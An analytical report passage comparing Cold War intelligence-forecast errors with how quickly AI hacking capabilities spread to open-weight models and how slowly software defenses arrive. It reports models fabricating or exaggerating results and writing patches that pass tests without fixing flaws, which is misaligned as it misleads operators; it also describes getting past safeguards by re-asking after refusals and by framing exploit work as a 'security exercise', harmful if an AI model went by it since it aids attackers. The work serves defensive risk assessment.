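Analysts also erred by assuming that past trends would continue. They used the very fast Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to later programs, but according to the CIA reviewers, the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again. In 1981 and 1982, analysts forecast about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming that Moscow would ignore the limits in an unratified arms treaty. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that Soviet planners had decided years earlier to stop at 6,200 to 6,500. Analysts missed political change for the same reason. In December 1988, they wrote in an official estimate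 that there was no convincing evidence of basic changes in the Soviet approach to nuclear war. Less than a week later, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

The accuracy error that Podvig documented began when analysts mistook upgraded Soviet missiles for a new generation. They had expected the next generation in the early 1980s and had already estimated its accuracy. When the Soviet Union tested improved versions of its existing missiles in 1977, analysts apparently concluded that the new generation had arrived early. They credited the missiles with the accuracy they had estimated for that generation. Engineers had mainly changed the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, leaving the rest of the missile almost unchanged. The mistake made the threat look both more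 immediate and more severe.

Worst-case assumptions can also combine into a forecast that is far less likely than any one of them. During the missile gap, analysts were unsure whether Soviet tests had succeeded, how many missiles the factories could make, and whether Soviet leaders wanted a maximum effort. Suppose the alarming answer to each question had a one-in-four chance of being right. If the answers were independent, the chance that all three were right would be 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6 percent. The answers were probably linked, since a government that wants a maximum effort will also expand its factories. That would make the combined chance higher, but still less than one in four.

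CIA analysts found a similar problem in their own work in 1982. Their forecast for each Soviet weapon looked reasonable, but building all of them would have required a huge and unlikely increase in spending. The analysts could not tell which programs Moscow would cut, so they kept them all in the forecast. By 1986 they had a statistical method for lowering the total without choosing among the programs. The director of the CIA's Soviet office proposed adding a footnote to that year's estimate to explain the problem, but it was not accepted, and the high forecasts continued.

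Some of the analysis came from organizations with a stake in the answer. The Air Force, which would operate most of the bombers and missiles that Congress bought in response, gave the highest estimates in both the bomber and missile gaps. In June 1961 it still expected up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower and more accurate figures. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, may be somewhat hard on the Air Force, but the figures support him on this point. Estimates from an interested party deserve extra checking, but they may still be correct. In 1966 the Air Force was alone in arguing, correctly, that the Soviet Union wanted at least as many long-range weapons as the United States.

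Secrecy prolonged some errors. In November 1957 a panel of experts, including Nitze, told President Eisenhower that the United States could be "critically vulnerable" to Soviet missiles by the end of 1959. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* recounts that the panel had not seen the U-2 photographs, which showed no sign of preparations for an attack. Eisenhower kept the flights secret because they violated Soviet airspace. The Soviet government already knew about them, so the secrecy mainly misled Americans. But publishing the photographs would probably not have ended the argument. The planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and CIA analysts with access to the photographs still forecast in August 1960 that the Soviet Union might have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963.

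Even when analysts found an error, officials could correct it so quietly that few people noticed. From 1976 the CIA had estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, and two administrations cited the resulting "spending gap" to argue for larger budgets. In 1982 CIA analysts found that the growth had been only about 2 percent. Officials told a congressional committee the next year, without publicity, and the defense secretary stopped mentioning the gap. As a remedy, the CIA reviewers of 1989 suggested that each annual estimate include a comparison with every forecast from the previous ten years. Comparing a forecast only with last year's can hide a persistent error, because each annual correction is small.

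### The danger of preemption

American analysts overestimated how willing Soviet leaders were to start a war, but they underestimated the risk that one would start through preemption, which means attacking an enemy who seems about to attack. Preemption differs from a preventive attack, which a country makes because it expects to be weaker later. A 1973 CIA paper acknowledged that Soviet military writers often favored preemption but judged that the risks would probably keep Moscow from making it a practical option.

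Hines learned that preemption had powerful supporters. Andrei Grechko, the defense minister from 1967 to 1976, wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Waiting to retaliate reminded him of 1941, when Germany caught the Soviet Union unprepared. He opposed spending on stronger silos, apparently because he wanted more missiles instead. Other leaders resisted him, and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing preemption. It never became official doctrine, but according to Burr and Savranskaya, it remained an option until the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, renounced it in 1980.

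Nearly all of the Soviet officials interviewed believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this partly on the layout of the Minuteman fields. Satellite photographs showed silos that were close together and poorly protected. This vulnerability frightened Washington, but the Soviet high command concluded that the missiles must be meant for use before an attack could reach them. In a crisis, American officials who dismissed preemption might have put their forces on alert to discourage a Soviet attack, and Soviet commanders might have taken the alert as the start of an American one.

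Interviews given years later are imperfect evidence, because memories fade and retired officials have reason to describe their country's policy as defensive. But that motive makes their admissions about preemption more believable, since those admissions made the policy look more dangerous. Hines doubts that the American misreading did much to drive the arms race, because Soviet industry would have kept building anyway. He thinks it mattered most for what might have happened in an extreme crisis.

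### The Soviet biological weapons program

The United States also largely missed a major Soviet weapons program. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments began to grasp the size of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

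Satellites had settled the missile gap because silos are hard to hide, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers that satellites could count, and the CIA reviewers found that it made forecasts of launcher numbers more accurate. But the biological convention did not provide for routine inspections, so a Soviet signature gave American analysts little new information.

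Someone who learned from the missile gap to halve every official forecast would have expected 200 to 350 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1970, about a fifth of the real number. Halving forecasts would not have helped with the biological program, because there was no accurate warning to discount. Doubling every forecast after the low estimates of the 1960s would have made the errors of the late 1970s worse. The agencies may have made a milder version of that mistake, as Garthoff suggests that they overestimated Soviet missile accuracy partly to compensate for underestimating it before.

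## How quickly do AI attack capabilities reach hostile users?

Anyone can test an open-weight AI model on the day it comes out, so one part of the adaptation buffer, the open-weight lag, is fairly easy to measure. Recent estimates of this lag for hacking range from about four to seven months. Some attackers don't have to wait that long, and others need extra time to turn a model into a working operation.

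### Matching new models with old ones

To measure the lag, researchers give the same tasks to a new open-weight model and to older closed ones. They look for the earliest closed model that did at least as well, then compare release dates:

open-weight lag = date the open model's weights became public − date a closed model first scored as high

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to a broad index of AI ability. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, and the best open score was 93 days behind. The 64-day figure is more useful for dating an attack capability because it measures the wait until people could download it, while the 93-day figure also includes the time since then.

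A lag in months doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a similar index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the best closed model already scored 60. Defenders can use the lag to prepare for a particular capability, but those who hope to stay ahead by using the newest model need to know the difference in ability.

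### The UK study of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

The researchers tested each model on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites and working out how a program operates without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suited an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in each attempt.

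At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires completing 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro was at least seven months behind the best closed models on this test. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2, the best open model at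 the time, better than it fits open models in general.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. A model may also stall because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated their abilities. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the researchers asked again.

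In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shortened since then, but the later figure is based on two models. Both came out too early to show whether open developers could match the large advances that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found that it hacked about as well as Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

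By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. In May 2026 it put the general lag at an average of four months since January. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, between two closed models, GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April.

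Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured AI models' hacking ability by time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The best closed models had a horizon of about three hours, and the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. *Import AI 452* reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months as well, based on one open model, GLM-5. Because that lag equals one doubling time, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

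| What researchers compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Length of hacking tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
| General index (Epoch AI) | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

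Part of the disagreement comes from which date researchers count from. For GLM-5.3, Epoch counts back from October, but CAISI had already assessed it as an open-weight model by September 17. The first closed models to score above 160 came out in April, so by Raschka's rule the lag was at most about five months, close to the lower end of AISI's range.

Open models seem to do relatively well on short exercises and fall further behind on long attacks. Test questions that appeared in their training data can also inflate their scores. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have been in its training data.

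Small errors in a model's capability score can cause large errors in the estimated lag in months. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a general score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below GPT-5's score, from August 2025, and the high end is above that of Opus 4.7, which came out four days before Kimi K2.6. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the scores of different models are probably often too high or too low together. Even so, a difference of one or two months between lag estimates is weak evidence of a real change.

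It is also unclear whether open models are catching up in general. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking shrank after 2025, but the estimate of their general lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### Cheaper attacks at the same lag

Falling costs can widen access even if the lag stays at five months. AISI priced a full run on the simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

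Lower prices also let attackers make more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in one run out of ten, and each run is independent. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 11 runs at $85 each, which gives a 69 percent chance of at least one success. At $46 each, the same money buys 21 runs and an 89 percent chance. Extra attempts help most when attackers can practice in private, for example by looking for a flaw in a copy of a browser on their own computer, because repeated failures on a live network may alert the defenders.

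A larger token budget can also make up for an older model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That gain is about 1.8 doublings, or roughly ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to pay five times as much could do now what would otherwise require a much later model. However, GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that extra tokens don't always help.

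A model with free weights can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) prices each chip at roughly $40,000, so the chips alone would cost about $1.4 million. Most users would rent computing power instead, and a rental company can notice abuse or keep payment records.

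That obstacle may not last long. In August 2025, Epoch researchers found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A criminal group might therefore rent a dangerous model after five months, while a lone hacker might wait closer to a year to run a similar one at home.

### Attackers who don't wait for open weights

For an attacker who relies on open-weight models, the adaptation buffer has three parts: the time from a clear forecast of the capability to the first closed model that has it, the lag before an open-weight model matches it, and the time needed to prepare an attack. For automated exploit writing, Mythos Preview came about four months after OpenAI's forecast. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong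 abilities about five months after that, so the first two parts lasted about nine months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

Other attackers can skip the second part. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the time a capable attacker needs to get a good enough model by any route. Some attackers may steal a closed model. A government may be able to use frontier models from its own country's companies, including unreleased ones. Both routes shorten the buffer, possibly to nothing if the attacker gets the model before outsiders know what it can do.

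Many attackers can misuse a closed model through an ordinary account. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models had made complex hacking tasks accessible to anyone able to install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both novices and fairly technical people had failed at some of these tasks when using 2025 chatbots. Safeguards make misuse harder, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to bypass as the other for some kinds of malicious request.

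Researchers measure the lag from a model's public release, but the company may have had the capability privately for months by then. Counting those months makes the lag longer, though defenders can use that time to prepare only if the company warns them.

Attackers can also get more out of models that are already public by building a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, divides up the work and checks the results. AISI reports that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40 percent compared with the best models using only a basic scaffold, though the difference has since shrunk.

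*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a scaffold for finding software flaws that took months to design and required specialized knowledge. Few attackers may be able to build a good scaffold, but the paper argues that state-backed groups and organized criminals already have the skills, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes it. Better scaffolds would therefore shorten the buffer first for skilled groups and later for novices.

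These routes can help defenders too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how the AI company Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines after commercial models refused to analyze material from a live attack. Measurements of how quickly attackers get a model should also cover whether defenders can use it.

### Sudden jumps

The average lag may be a poor guide after an unusually large advance. In July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview appeared, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the available points, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but the test gave points for partial progress, such as making the engine crash. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved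 it for an average of 20 flaws.

Measuring the lag by total score would have made Kimi K3 look closer to a dangerous capability than it was. GLM-5.3 soon completed the missing step. By the fall, it had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It was less reliable on longer operations. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

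How long a jump in AI capabilities protects defenders may depend on how trailing developers catch up. Some may use distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. If distillation is much of the reason the lag is short, open developers should take longer to match a model that few people can use. That would give defenders more time, but judging by GLM-5.3, the extra time may be short in hacking.

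### From a test score to a usable attack

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of its ten runs. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a path to the end existed. An attacker on a real network has to get in, may find no such path, and can lose access after one careless step.

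Models also make mistakes that someone has to catch. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a model that exaggerated its findings and invented results, so its operators had to check its work instead of leaving the attack to run. The need for checking lengthens the buffer most for novices, who may not recognize a false result.

Real operations can also last far longer than a 20-hour exercise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites data showing that intruders stayed inside networks for a week or less in about 42 percent of intrusions and for more than a month in 39 percent, including 6 percent in which they stayed for more than a year. These figures are only a rough measure of attackers' patience, since some of the short intrusions may have ended because defenders noticed them. They also exclude the time attackers spent preparing.

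An attacker who wants money needs servers that are hard to trace, a way to pressure the victim and a way to collect payment without being caught. A model can help with some of this, but a beginner who downloads one still has to assemble the rest. An established ransomware group already has all of these and may need only days to add a new model to its operation. The setup work can therefore give defenders much more time to prepare for attacks by novices, but almost no extra time against experienced groups.

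Some attackers have already begun using open-source AI agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found them in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026.

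## How long do software defenses take to arrive?

A software fix can reach most users of a web browser within days or weeks of being written, but fixes may take months to reach a company's servers and more than a year to reach hospital equipment. First, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it is real, report it privately and wait for a patch. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws, but has sped up the other steps much less.

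### From discovery to patch

Much of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reports to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Finding candidate software flaws is now fast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2.

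A candidate is a model's guess until someone reproduces it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94 percent to be real. Anthropic says this human review limits every later step. By October, after six months of scanning, reviewers had checked about 6,000 candidates. At that pace, the firms would need more than two and a half years to check the rest, even if the models found nothing new.

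Anthropic next reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and normally gives them 90 days before it publishes the details. According to VulnCheck, a security company, Anthropic may add 14 days if the maintainers are close to a fix. Anthropic also considers how many reports a project already has, so maintainers may not hear of a confirmed flaw right away. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers may also find a flaw before Anthropic reports it.

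To move faster, Anthropic now sends many reports without the outside check. It has sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports this way, which leaves maintainers to check whether the flaws are real. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He found that 19 of 34 reports on curl did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

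Patching speed depends largely on who owns the code. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Anthropic as saying that users of its Claude Opus 4.7 model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because companies were fixing their own software. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had found.

### What the repair ledger shows

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Garrity counted the entries in November for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

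By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. But Anthropic's dashboard, updated the same day, lists 629 patched flaws, or about 12 percent. There was a similar mismatch in September, and the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't explain it. Between the September and November counts, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Clearing the remaining reports would take more than 50 years at the ledger's pace, but about three and a half years at the dashboard's.

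Neither figure is a good forecast, because many of the reports are so new that maintainers have had little time to respond. The number of reported but unfixed flaws in the ledger more than doubled after Garrity's September count. Maintainers will also reject some reports, as Stenberg did. The ledger doesn't give a typical time from report to patch, and a flaw counts as fixed once maintainers release a patch, even if no one has installed it.

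The ledger also leaves out fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. It therefore measures the part of the project where repair is probably slowest. The glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic has listed twice, though Garrity sees the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

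Even on the more favorable count, Anthropic is reporting flaws much faster than maintainers are fixing them. It is less clear how much danger the backlog creates. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

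### Can AI write the patches?

If AI could also write reliable patches, maintainers could clear the backlog faster. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the software company 1Password, tested two frontier models on six serious, complicated flaws. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and left the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Both models rarely succeeded. They often closed one route and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Simpler flaws may be easier to fix, and the researchers still recommend using models if engineers who know the code supervise them.

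In an earlier experiment, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams with identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to repair its own computer and another to break into the opponent's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the results across the 46 computers.

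| Result | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success. Under the two stricter measures, they succeeded less often than attackers, but the differences could be due to chance. With only 46 machines, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides were equal.

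The last measure is also hard to interpret. Attackers failed to enter 33 machines, but only seven of those met the full standard for defense. On the rest, the defender had fixed nothing or had interrupted the service. The clearest result is the drop from 25 machines to 11 once the service had to stay available. Hospitals and factories also need to avoid interruptions when they install a patch, so they test it first. The contest didn't include the delay from such testing, because each defender had full control of its machine and could apply a fix at once.

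### From patch to installation

A finished patch still has to reach each machine that needs it. Xiao and colleagues note that Firefox and Windows update quickly by industry standards. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports slower figures for organizations in general, from a study by the credit-rating company Moody's.

| Where the patch has to go | How long it takes |
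|---|---|
| Firefox | median of 19 days from public fix to release in early 2026; releases are now weekly, and users must restart the browser |
| Windows computers on Microsoft's automatic service | 7 days to reach 90% of devices; forced restart on day 11 |
| Organizations' systems, for flaws attackers are known to use | median of 87 days |
| Organizations' systems, for other flaws | median of 107 days |
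| Hospital devices | sometimes over a year |
| Industrial equipment | often until the next scheduled maintenance |

The Moody's figures use data from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so organizations may have sped up since. A median also doesn't show how slow the slowest half were. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* says Moody's also found that in any given month, close to 40 percent of organizations had a flaw more than 45 days old that attackers were known to use.

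Good measurements for hospital and industrial equipment are harder to find. ARPA-H's figure of over a year describes what can happen in health care and may not be typical. According to Xiao and colleagues, industrial equipment often faces the same obstacles as hospital devices, including fixed maintenance schedules. AI may help a vendor write and test a fix, but a hospital still can't restart a machine while a patient depends on it.

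### Why a patch can open a window

A patch protects users who install it immediately, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is, so users who wait may be in more danger than before its release. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

Open-source developers often publish corrected code before they release the updated program, so the fix is public before ordinary users can install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied this period for Epoch AI. The researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built an attack that worked on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. A user only had to open a web page for the attack to be able to read files on their computer.

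Each attack took the model at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. If every fix shipped in the next weekly release, it would be public for at most seven days before users could get it. An attacker who needed two days would then have up to five days to use the attack, compared with 17 under the earlier median of 19 days. Users who don't restart their browser stay exposed for longer.

The price of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser, where the model failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed on Chrome. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

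The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and then ship them quickly.

Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. In Anthropic's Windows tests, Mythos Preview worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. It finished all eight of its complete attacks before the patch would have reached any device on Microsoft's automatic patching service. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of them. A company that used the ratings to decide which patches could wait might have delayed fixing flaws that the model could trigger.

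Open-source projects often let trusted developers prepare a fix in secret, but a single hint from one of them could now be enough to reveal the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about.

### How soon attackers strike

Estimates of when attackers first use a flaw range from a week before its disclosure to about nine months after. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites a Google finding that in 2025 attackers struck an average of seven days before the patch or disclosure. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days from disclosure to first use in the third quarter of 2026, with 71 percent of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).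 But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days across 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue.

These figures can all be right because they describe different sets of flaws. Rapid7 studied 43 serious flaws that attackers had just begun to use. Heaton's sample includes many older ones, and 47 percent of them entered the catalogue more than a year after publication. The government started the catalogue only in 2021, so some flaws entered it long after the first attack. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can also pull a mean below zero. Heaton's median doesn't rule out very fast attacks, since about one flaw in eight entered the catalogue by the day it was published.

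Attackers now exploit flaws faster than they used to. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took at least a month to exploit. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who had a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

Organizations typically take 87 days to patch, but they are not necessarily in danger for the 12 weeks that remain after Rapid7's three days, because the first attack anywhere in the world may come long before an attack on a particular company. Attackers also never use most flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset, so a company can reduce much of its risk by patching those first, provided it can recognize them within days.

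### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides may favor attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) traces the argument to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find them all. But a system that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough may eventually find every one.

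A simple model shows how the advantage can shift. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds flaws independently of the other:

flaws open to attack = 100 × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find and fix)

If both shares are 10 percent, 9 flaws are open to attack. The number rises to 25 at 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about 1 at 99 percent. Even at 99 percent, attackers have a 63 percent chance of knowing at least one open flaw. But an attack may need more than one, as the later Firefox attacks did. Defenders also do better than this calculation suggests if both sides use similar AI models and therefore find the same flaws.

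The model also shows why slow repair matters. Suppose both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, but defenders fix only half of what they find. About 50 flaws are then open, compared with 9 if defenders fix everything they find. So when both sides get better at finding flaws, users can be worse off until repairs catch up.

The argument is weaker because new code keeps adding flaws. Murphy and Stone point out that even security fixes can introduce new ones, and they cite an expectation that AI will lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend". But developers can search new code before anyone else sees it. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for it to be fixed before release. The number of flaws can still fall if developers catch new ones at least as fast as they create them.

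Abandoned software never reaches the later phase. If nobody writes patches, the defenders' share in the formula stays at zero, and improving the attackers' search from 10 to 90 percent raises the number of open flaws from 10 to 90. The owner has to replace the software or isolate it. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by November. Some of them may just be busy, but if they never answer, their users are as unsafe as they would be with abandoned software.

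Other organizations don't install the patches available to them. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations," companies with old software, few security staff and slow procedures. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

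This neglect may have made some sense while skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one-in-ten chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so an attack that takes $10,000 of skilled labor loses money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defenses are no worse. The threat of arrest may still deter some attackers, and small companies benefit when their suppliers update software automatically. But many small companies also run systems of their own that no supplier will fix.

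Experts interviewed by Axios expect defenders to see gains from AI two to three years after attackers start to automate. The gap may be longer at late-adopting companies, which Murphy and Stone say tend to increase their security spending only after a successful attack. Even if AI can write patches quickly, it can't prevent the attack that prompts a company to start work.

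## How can one calculate whether a defense will come too late?

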